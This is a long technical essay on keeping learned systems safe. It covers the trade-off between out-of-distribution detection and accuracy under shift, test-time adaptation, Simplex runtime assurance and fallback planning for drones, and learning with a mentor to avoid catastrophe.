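To generalise well, a drone's vision model should still recognise trees with high confidence in fog, which is a covariate shift. For detection to work, the model's confidence should fall when a crane appears and it has no class for cranes, so that the monitor raises an alarm. One model can in principle do both, because fog and an unseen class are different kinds of shift. But many systems take both the answer and the alarm from the model's output probabilities, and training that lowers confidence on cranes can also lower it on trees in fog.

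### What detection training does to accuracy

A detector added to a finished model can't make the model's answers worse, because it only reads what the model computes. Detection and accuracy can conflict when engineers train the model itself to be easier to monitor. In *outlier exposure*, they collect pictures of things outside the model's classes and train the model to minimise the ordinary classification loss plus λ times a detection loss. The detection loss is lowest when the model gives every class equal probability on these pictures.

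*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. "Missed" below is the share of images from unseen classes that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of images from familiar classes.

| Training | Right, clean pictures | Right, noisy pictures | Unseen classes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
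| Even probabilities on outliers | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| High energy on outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| POEM, which picks the most informative outliers | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |

Training for even probabilities made detection far better but lowered accuracy on noisy pictures by about 15 points. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, so a team that tested only on clean pictures would not have noticed the loss.

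The same training raised the average error rate across 15 types of corruption from 23.6% to 32.4%, but the effect varied by type. The error rate rose from 42% to 82% on pictures blurred as if by frosted glass and fell slightly on pictures with altered contrast.

The effect also depended on the weight λ, and the smallest weight gave most of the improvement in detection. In a separate comparison, a λ of 0.0005 cut the share of missed pictures from 35.2% to 8.4% but raised the error rate on noisy pictures from 9.6% to 13.6%. A λ a thousand times larger cut the missed share only to 5.6% and raised the error rate to 18.5%. For the energy method, the smallest weight improved detection without reducing accuracy.

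The conflict nearly vanished with larger pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, where training for even probabilities left accuracy on noisy pictures at 74.8%. This is weak evidence against the conflict, because the training hardly improved detection. The detector still missed 53.6% of pictures from unseen classes, down from 58.2%.

### The lower bound

Zhang and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem they call the *sensitive-robust dilemma*. For a classifier with K classes, they prove that

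L_noisy ≥ C − √2 · E[√(L_det − log K)] − 2d.

L_noisy is the average loss on familiar classes in bad conditions, where the loss on a picture is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. L_det is the detection loss on a picture of an unseen class, and E averages over such pictures. L_det can't fall below log K, which it reaches when every class gets the same probability. The last term, d, is the largest value, over all pairs of available models, of how much the two disagree on noisy pictures minus how much they disagree on unseen classes. C is a constant that depends on the data and the available models.

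The proof has three steps:

1. A low detection loss means that the model's probabilities on unseen classes are nearly even.
2. If d is small, its probabilities on noisy pictures of familiar classes must be nearly even too.
3. Nearly even probabilities are far from the right answer, which should have a probability close to 1, so the loss on noisy pictures is high.

C is 0.8 if there are ten classes, the labels are never in doubt, and the available models include one that always gives every class the same probability. If d is 0.1, a model that is perfectly unsure about unseen classes has a loss of at least 0.6 on noisy pictures. If the model instead gave one class 90% on every unseen-class picture, the middle term would be about 1.9 and the bound would be negative, so it would not rule out any possible loss.

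A model can have a loss of 0.6 and make no errors if it always gives the right answer a probability of about 55%. The theorem therefore shows that confidence must fall on noisy pictures, but the evidence that accuracy also falls comes from experiments.

The bound also gives no information in this example once d reaches 0.4. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice, because some unseen-class pictures closely resemble familiar ones, and detectors most need to catch these. But d is a maximum over all available models, so if a flexible network can tell noisy familiar pictures from unseen classes, it can treat them very differently, and d is large. The theorem explains how uncertainty on unseen classes can spread to noisy familiar pictures, but doesn't prove that it must. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't cover detectors with their own output branch.

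### Leaving a margin for noisy pictures

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCONE, an earlier attempt to balance the two aims. SCONE learns from unlabelled "wild" data that a system collects in use, a mixture of familiar pictures, noisy pictures of familiar classes, and pictures of unseen classes. Its predecessor, WOODS, trained a detector to reject as much of this mixture as possible while still accepting the labelled training pictures. This puts the detector's boundary so tightly around the training pictures that it also rejects the noisy pictures of familiar classes.

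SCONE requires the energy of most training pictures to be below a negative threshold η, well inside the boundary at zero. This pushes the boundary outwards, so noisy pictures close to the training pictures fall inside it. For two classes, Bai and colleagues proved that this works perfectly if every noisy picture has a training picture of the same class within a distance δ in the network's features, the classifier's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and η is below −log 2 − Lδ/2. The proof therefore assumes the shift is mild in the network's features.

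| Margin η | Right, noisy pictures | Unseen classes missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

SCONE with a margin of −10 was more accurate on the noisy pictures than a network with ordinary training, which got 75.1% of them right. But at that margin SCONE missed five times as many unseen-class pictures as WOODS, and a wider margin made detection worse. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.5% to 65.3%, but the share of unseen-class pictures missed also rose, from 10.5% to 27.1%.

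Some of the harm that SCONE repairs has a simpler cause than the one the theorem describes. WOODS learned to reject noisy pictures of familiar classes when they appeared in its wild data. Its accuracy on noisy test pictures was 76.4% when the wild data contained no noisy pictures and 52.8% when half of the data was noisy. An operator who trains a detector on whatever the drone has filmed could make the same mistake.

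In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SCONE got 78.8% of noisy pictures right, while the ordinary network got 87.4%. But SCONE was designed to learn from noisy pictures, and they trained it without any.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues' own method, *decoupled uncertainty learning* (DUL), uses one quantity to classify an input and another to detect whether it is out of distribution. The network's outputs define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With two classes, Dirichlet distributions with parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both average 90% for the first class and 10% for the second, but the typical spread around that average is 3 percentage points with the first set of parameters and 9 with the second. DUL takes its answer and confidence from the average. Its detector uses only the spread, which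 expresses *distributional uncertainty*, doubt that arises because the input is unlike the training data.

DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier on outliers. One term in the loss increases the spread on outliers, and another penalises any change in the average prediction. DUL reached 88.0% accuracy on noisy pictures, slightly above the ordinary network, and missed 5.9% of unseen-class pictures. Its error rate over the 15 types of corruption was 23.7%, almost the same as the ordinary network's. POEM missed the fewest unseen-class pictures, 3.3%, but had lost accuracy on noisy pictures.

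The most informative test added DUL's second term to the older methods. With it, the energy method's accuracy on noisy pictures recovered from 79.0% to 87.5%, while its missed share rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. This works because energy can rise while the probabilities stay the same. The method that trains for even probabilities also recovered its accuracy, but its missed share rose from 6.6% to 29.6%, because it can't both flatten the probabilities and keep them unchanged. This suggests that the training objective is the main source of the conflict.

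### When adaptation hides the signal

Test-time adaptation can cause the opposite problem. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts the network during use to reduce the *entropy* of its predicted class probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probabilities are equal, so TENT pushes the network towards the confidence that outlier exposure is meant to prevent.

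*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) presented itself as the first work on adapting when some inputs belong to unseen classes. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on corrupted images, comparing TENT with a simpler method that only updates the network's normalisation statistics.

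| Corrupted test set | Detection AUROC, simple → TENT | Accuracy, simple → TENT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.804 → 0.654 | 84.2% → 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.725 → 0.650 | 57.2% → 54.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 0.611 → 0.498 | 37.0% → 29.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.559 → 0.513 | 43.6% → 45.8% |

Detection got worse on every set. Only on ImageNet-C did accuracy improve in return; on the others TENT lost on both counts.

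Zhao and colleagues trace the loss of detection to the length of the network's feature vector. The logit for a class is the length of that class's weight vector, times the length of the feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. TENT leaves the class weights fixed and raises confidence mostly by lengthening the feature vector, which scales up all the logits, rather than by turning it towards the right class. Feature vectors are normally shorter for unseen classes, and many detectors depend on that difference. TENT lengthens them for every input, which makes the difference less useful.

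In *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) proposed reducing entropy on inputs that probably belong to known classes and increasing it on the rest. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10-C substantially, to 0.923, in tests by Zhao and colleagues. But the method needs a detector to sort the inputs first. Even the best entropy threshold, chosen in hindsight, put 24% of the CIFAR-10-C images and 33% of the ImageNet-C images in the wrong group, where adaptation moves their entropy in the wrong direction.

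Zhao and colleagues' remedy, ROSETTA, replaces the entropy increase with two terms, one that turns the features of probably familiar inputs towards their class and one that shortens the features of probably unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10-C, it reached 84.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.938. A little of the trade-off remained, since removing the shortening term raised accuracy to 85.7% but lowered the AUROC to 0.856. On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA's AUROC was still only 0.574, too low for a drone to rely on.

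Entropy reduction can also become harmful as adaptation continues. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) tested TENT on snowy ImageNet pictures. Accuracy and detection both improved briefly, then deteriorated until the network gave almost every picture the same answer. Filtering out the least certain pictures didn't prevent this. Their replacement lets the network assign some belief to "I do not know" and keeps that share close to what it was before adaptation. With this method, both accuracy and detection improved steadily.

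### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

Several studies found that more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting unseen classes, which would mean that generalisation research improves detection without separate work on it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, point out that those studies varied the network design or the training data along with the accuracy, and that two of them tested few detectors. They kept the design and data the same by testing 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of one standard network, which differed only in how their developers had trained them on ImageNet.

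Among models no more accurate than the original training recipe (76.2%), better classifiers tended to be better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08). Some modern recipes, such as those that blend pairs of training pictures, compress the network's features and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in results, far more than either did alone, so an engineer who switches to a more accurate model should test the monitor again. Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors based on distances or feature statistics were usually the most stable. They measured accuracy on familiar pictures, so their results bear only indirectly on accuracy under shift.

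*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 500 models on animal photographs, tissue slides and satellite images. It used five measures: accuracy on familiar data, robustness to shift (the share of that accuracy kept when the data shift), resistance to deliberate attack, calibration, and detection of out-of-distribution inputs. For most pairs of measures, one explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. However, calibration and robustness to shift rose together on all three tasks.

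CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that funded the work, concludes in its summary that a good result on one measure does not guarantee good results on the others. It also concludes that engineers can often improve one measure without harming another. Fine-tuning a pretrained model improved several measures at once, while combining models into ensembles improved every measure except detection.

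These results don't contradict the dilemma. Corso and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each family of training methods before computing the correlations, and none of the families was outlier exposure. Their foreign inputs were also easy to detect, such as satellite images shown to an animal classifier, or pure noise. The study shows that accuracy under shift and detection seldom conflict when models aren't trained to improve detection at the expense of that accuracy.

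### The part of the conflict that remains

Most of the conflict therefore comes from training objectives that use the same score to choose an answer and to flag unfamiliar inputs, but some of it is unavoidable. If fog is so thick that a tree and a crane look identical in an image, any model must either answer both or reject both.

Engineers also have to decide which shifted inputs the model should try to answer. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that many uses call for good answers under mild covariate shift, and that using a model's uncertainty to flag such shifts works directly against this. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* disputes that models should generalise to every covariate shift, especially where errors have serious consequences. Such shifts range from harmless corruption to marks that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them. For the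 drone, somebody has to decide how much fog is too much, and that decision determines whether flagging a fogged picture of a tree counts as a success or a false alarm.

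## What should a system do once it detects trouble?

An alarm is useful only if the system still has a safe action available and enough time to take it. Engineers therefore have to choose the fallback before deployment, and sometimes restrict normal operation so that the fallback remains available. Hodge and colleagues treat this planning as part of deploying a model, and say that developers should set out, for each alert, the immediate action, how to assess the alert's importance, and the steps to fix its cause.

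### The Simplex design

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. It is the best-known form of *runtime assurance*, in which a separate mechanism checks commands while the system is running and overrides unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that repeats many times a second:

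1. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, a switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the switch uses the backup controller's command instead.

If the system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, each cycle leaves it in another such state. This holds whatever the advanced controller does, so engineers have to verify only the backup, the monitor and the switch. They can replace the neural network without repeating that work.

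Fighter aircraft use this design to avoid hitting the ground. The pilot is the advanced controller, and the backup, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), can perform only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

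Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra components cost money and can fail. The design also depends on the backup running when needed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if an operating system fault crashes the backup controller or the switching software.

### How late can the alarm come?

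A system that is safe now may already be unable to avoid an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup controller, starting there, can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. The *recovery set* contains all such states, and the switch has to hand control to the backup controller before the system leaves this set.

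Suppose a drone is flying at speed v towards a crane, its backup brakes at a constant deceleration a, and t seconds pass between the alarm and the start of braking. It then needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

If the drone is flying at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second, it covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 40 metres while braking. The alarm must therefore come while the drone is still at least 50 metres from the crane.

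| Speed | Latest alarm, 0.5 s delay | Latest alarm, 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 52.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 80 m |

If the alarm comes half a second late, at 40 metres instead of 50, the drone hits the crane at 10 m/s. The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If it checks every tenth of a second, a drone at 20 m/s moves two metres between checks, so the switch should act at 52 metres.

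These figures are only as accurate as the model of the backup. If a heavy parcel reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the drone needs 60 metres, and a monitor still set to 50 will trigger the brakes too late. If the engineers assume much weaker brakes than the drone has, the monitor will interrupt many safe flights. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recovery set as the main constraint on a safe switching rule.

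For a system as simple as the braking drone, engineers can calculate the recovery set in advance. For a more complex system, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe. This takes computing power during operation, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more small errors in the model affect its outcome.

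### Acting late and handing back control

Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment to act, because its designers wanted very few false alarms. They listed their requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary climb would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them unprotected.

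Researchers in 1995 studied how late an automatic system should take over by having pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start the recovery when they felt they had to. The resulting rule is based on the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. If the system takes over with less than 1.5 seconds left, the designers do not count the intervention as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

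A late alarm is rarely false because the danger is nearly certain by then. An alarm triggered by an unfamiliar image comes earlier but is a much weaker sign that harm will follow. The right balance also depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention would do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

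The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the advanced controller may cause the same danger again, and the system will flip back and forth between the two controllers. This can wear out motors, and it can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time, long enough for the system to settle. Other designs avoid abrupt switching by changing the advanced controller's command only as much as safety requires, so that a drone approaching a wall would slow down gradually instead of braking hard at the boundary.

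### Keeping a fallback within reach

The braking calculation assumes that the monitor has the distance to the crane. In the running example it doesn't, because the vision model never marked the boom. In a robot, the information a Simplex monitor needs often comes from the same model that has failed.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a controller for this situation. It builds on *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Their version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan relies on the vision model, while the fallback plan uses only measurements that remain accurate without it, such as the drone's own speed and tilt. The two plans have to meet three conditions:

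- The fallback plan stays within the safety limits under any expected wind and any vision error up to a stated bound.
- The fallback plan ends in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps.
- Both plans start with the same action.

Because the two plans share a first action, the drone has already taken the first step of a valid fallback plan when the alarm comes, and it can carry out the rest without having to devise a new one. The drone must also be able to stay in the recovery set without vision. A drone that has landed in a field can do this, since it no longer needs to detect obstacles. Sinha and colleagues proved that the system stays within its limits as long as a valid pair of plans exists at the start and the monitor signals no later than the first vision error above the bound.

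Engineers have to choose that bound. A large bound makes the drone fly cautiously even in good conditions, because it must always allow for large errors, while a small one triggers the fallback more often.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan that could get it to the far side. A comparison drone flew normally and looked for a fallback only after its vision failed, and it came down on the road. In another simulation, a drone that lost its vision while landing broke off the landing and flew up into open space, while a drone whose controller had no fallback plan crashed. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

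A third experiment used a realistic monitor. A simulated aircraft had to taxi down a runway within six metres of the centre line, guided by a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. The monitor used reconstruction error to detect trouble, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues set the monitor's threshold by a form of conformal prediction, using 100 practice runs with known positions, and then tested it on 900 more.

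With a target failure rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback cut short would otherwise have ended in failure, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues report a false-alarm rate near zero even with a 5% target, but they count an alarm as false only if the vision error never exceeded the bound in that run, and some errors above the bound would have done no harm.

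The guarantee took 100 practice runs, whereas retraining would take tens of thousands of labelled images. But the practice runs must include failures. To promise a miss rate of 5%, the method needs at least 20 runs in which the vision system failed, and with fewer it has to raise the alarm all the time. The practice runs also have to come from the same mix of conditions as the later ones, or the guarantee weakens by the total variation distance between the two. The method therefore suits a shift that engineers expect and can rehearse, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe. It also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief shower can end the run.

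### Fallback goals from foundation models

In those simulations, engineers told the drone in advance where it could land. In an unfamiliar city nobody may have marked the safe places, and a roof that was safe yesterday may be on fire today. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, built a system called FORTRESS that uses foundation models, which are large models with broad pretraining, to find a fallback on the spot. It works in three stages:

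1. During normal flight, a model that handles both images and text marks places that match a written description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The system stores their positions.
2. Also in advance, a language model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An embedding model, which converts text to a list of numbers, measures how close a description of a scene is to each danger. A scene counts as unsafe if it is closer than nearly all known safe scenes.
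3. After an alarm, a planner looks for a path to a stored place that avoids both obstacles and unsafe scenes. If it finds none, it tries another place.

FORTRESS consults foundation models before an emergency because they are too slow to consult during one. On the test drone, marking landing places took 5.8 seconds on average, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s would travel 116 metres. Planning a path took 1.3 seconds, during which it would travel about 26 metres, and checking a scene took about a hundredth of a second.

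In a simulated city where people, cars and fire engines occupied some of the roofs, FORTRESS found and carried out a safe plan more than 90% of the time. The failures came when every roof was unsafe. One comparison method avoided obstacles but ignored what they were, and flew to places such as a rooftop party. Another kept away from every object it detected and often found no plan. Ganai and colleagues also ran FORTRESS on a real drone.

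A fallback of this kind has to generalise too. The image model sometimes proposed landing places near people or cars, so FORTRESS depends on its danger check to reject them. With two of the three embedding models below, that check was much less accurate on a real robot than on invented scenes, but with the third it was more accurate. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of safe scenes and the share of unsafe scenes that the check classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

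| Embedding model | Boat, invented scenes | Car, invented scenes | Walking robot, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A team that chose its embedding model using the invented scenes would have rejected Qwen2, which worked best on the robot. Asking a reasoning model, o3-mini, whether each scene was safe gave steadier results (0.83, 0.83 and 0.87) but took about three seconds per answer. FORTRESS can beat direct questioning, but only with the right embedding model, and identifying that model required data from the real robot.

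A system can use a learned fallback without trusting it by checking each of its plans before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proves that such checks can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. If the backup's latest plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In the paper's simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. This works for collisions because software can calculate whether two flight paths cross. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a roof is on fire, which makes the most novel part of FORTRESS the hardest to check.

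### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it is safe if the system can stay where it stops without causing harm. That is usually true of a parked car or a landed drone, but not of a car stopped in the fast lane. Even pulling over can injure someone, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. Some systems can't come to rest, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft fly in a safe circle and that a spacecraft enter a safe orbit. The aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out.

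*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out an ordered series of fallbacks for when none of a robot's normal actions is safe. The robot first tries a safe stop. If that fails, it backs up to the last position where it had a safe action, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control. This order assumes that engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre for every state in which the robot may operate. The paper also recommends that developers report how often robots use each fallback as well as how often they collide, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful.

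With *degraded operation*, the system continues its task under tighter limits, such as a lower speed or a larger gap to other vehicles. This is safe if the remaining sensors are good enough for the easier task. In fog that cuts visibility to 30 metres, a drone with the brakes in the table could fly at 15 m/s if the monitor recognised an obstacle as soon as it came into view. Degraded operation is a good response to blurred or noisy input, but slowing down doesn't help with an unseen class, such as the crane, if the model can't recognise it at any distance.

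A system can also switch to a backup controller and continue its full task. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a *recovery controller*, which gets the system out of danger and returns control, from a *reversionary controller*, which finishes the job in place of the advanced one. The reversionary controller's task is much harder. A recovery controller such as Auto GCAS needs one manoeuvre, but a backup that completes a delivery has to navigate, avoid obstacles and land. Carrying on is the right choice when stopping would be more dangerous, as over a crowd, and it is safe only if engineers have verified the backup for the rest of the trip. If a simple controller can meet that standard, it may be better to use it all the time.

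The choice of response also affects what the system can do later. A drone that repeatedly turns away from obstacles may avoid every collision but run out of battery far from a landing site. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this by checking not only for collisions, as is usual, but also whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

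### Learning when doing nothing is safe

A system that always has a safe fallback could in principle learn by trial which unfamiliar inputs it can handle, with no human to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows when this is possible. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts on an existing policy. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner sees the reward of acting only when it acts, so it learns nothing while it abstains.

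Inputs are points in space, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Acting is beneficial at the origin, and the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance. The learner's regret is how much less reward it gets than it would by always making the better choice. The aim is for regret per round to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

Liaw and Plaut first proved that a learner needs caution. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, but an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if far-off inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

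Their next theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose LT − 1 every time, and the learner can't tell which without trying. It may miss a total reward of T if it never acts, and may lose almost LT if it acts even once, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T either way. This means that a drone that meets only completely unfamiliar scenes can't safely learn whether to act.

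Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, and always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the region into small cubes.
3. Act on inputs in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the average reward there is negative, then abstain in that cube for good.

For inputs in n dimensions, the regret is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr[distance ≥ ln T],

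where σ measures the noise in the rewards. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this grows more slowly than T, so caution eventually costs almost nothing per round. Eventually can be a long time. With one-dimensional inputs, L + σ² = 1 and the hidden constant ignored, the first term exceeds T after a million rounds, which is worse than never acting. After a billion rounds it is still 43% of T. More dimensions make it much worse, and a camera image has thousands.

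The theorem also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, but a drone's images come in long runs of similar scenes. The learner has to know L and σ, and similar inputs must have similar rewards, which fails if a thin cable is the only difference between a safe path and a crash. Abstaining must be harmless in every round, which is true for an image filter but not for a drone in mid-air.

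Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that the learner makes mistakes inside the trusted region and that this region grows with T, so any given loss becomes acceptable if the learner runs for long enough. That makes sense for money or damaged parcels, but it is a poor model of a death, which later good flights can't make up for.

### Limits that need no alarm

Every method so far fails if the alarm doesn't come. Other measures limit harm without anyone having to detect that the model is wrong.

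A speed limit is the simplest safeguard. Halving the drone's speed from 20 to 10 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 50 metres to 15 and its impact energy by three quarters. Similarly, limiting the force of a robot arm's motors keeps the arm from crushing a hand, whatever the software commands. Engineers should enforce such limits in the motor controller or the hardware, where the learned model can't override them. The drawback is that a speed limit applies on every trip, including the many on which the model makes no mistake.

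Chemical plants add an *independent trip system*. Ordinary control software keeps a reactor's temperature and pressure where the operators want them. The trip system is a separate device with its own pressure sensor, logic and valve. It shuts off the feed if the pressure passes a fixed limit, whether or not the control software seems reliable.

Keeping the control system and the trip separate matters more than the quality of either. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in ten years and the trip fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen together about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of control failures also disable the trip, perhaps because the two share a sensor. Both then fail together about once in 170 years, although neither part has become less reliable. For the drone, a radar that brakes for any solid object ahead would be more independent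 than a second vision model, because it can detect a crane without recognising it.

Developers can also limit a model to actions that people can undo. A hospital might let a model move a scan up the radiologist's list but not discharge a patient. Software developers confine agents to sandboxes for a similar reason. Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it before its effects spread.

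In a *staged release*, the operator starts with a few systems and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company makes 6,000 drone flights a day, and a software update contains a fault that causes a crash on one flight in 500. If the whole fleet gets the update at once, the company can expect 12 crashes on the first day. If only 1% of flights use it, the company can expect one crash in about eight days, and can then withdraw the update. At that rate, a fault that appears once in a million flights would take about 45 years to show up. A staged release also tests the update only under the conditions where it starts, so a trial over open desert would reveal little about how the drones cope with cranes.

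## When can a human be the fallback?

People can often deal with situations that no engineer foresaw, so many systems hand over to a person when their output looks doubtful. This helps only if the system asks in time, someone is free to answer, and that person is more likely to be right than the system. Learning theorists have proved what an agent can achieve when a reliable mentor answers every question immediately, but hospitals and robotaxi operators have to rely on people who may be busy, inattentive or wrong.

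### A mentor who always answers

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't learn by trial and error because some mistakes are catastrophic, meaning that they cause harm nobody can repair. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is the product of its payoffs.

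An agent's chance of staying safe over many steps is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks accumulate quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, and raising that to 99% would require 99.999% safety per step. Most learning theory, including Liaw and Plaut's work on cautious learners, adds rewards across steps instead of multiplying them, so good steps can make up for a terrible one.

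Let π^m(x) be the action the mentor takes on input x. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t).

The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. This is demanding, because an agent set up for a longer run has to be safer over the whole run, not just at each step. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes the payoffs, since in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

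Being able to ask a mentor is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the dangerous action on about 450,000 steps. If that action has an average risk of one in 40,000,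 the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. The risk rises gradually from zero at the edge of each section, so narrower sections contain smaller risks. With a million sections, the same agent would avoid catastrophe about 88% of the time.

### How the agent can succeed

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In one version of the theorem, the class has a finite VC dimension d and no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. Another version allows any sequence of inputs but needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of the class's complexity. For two possible actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

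1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. On a small random share of steps, ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
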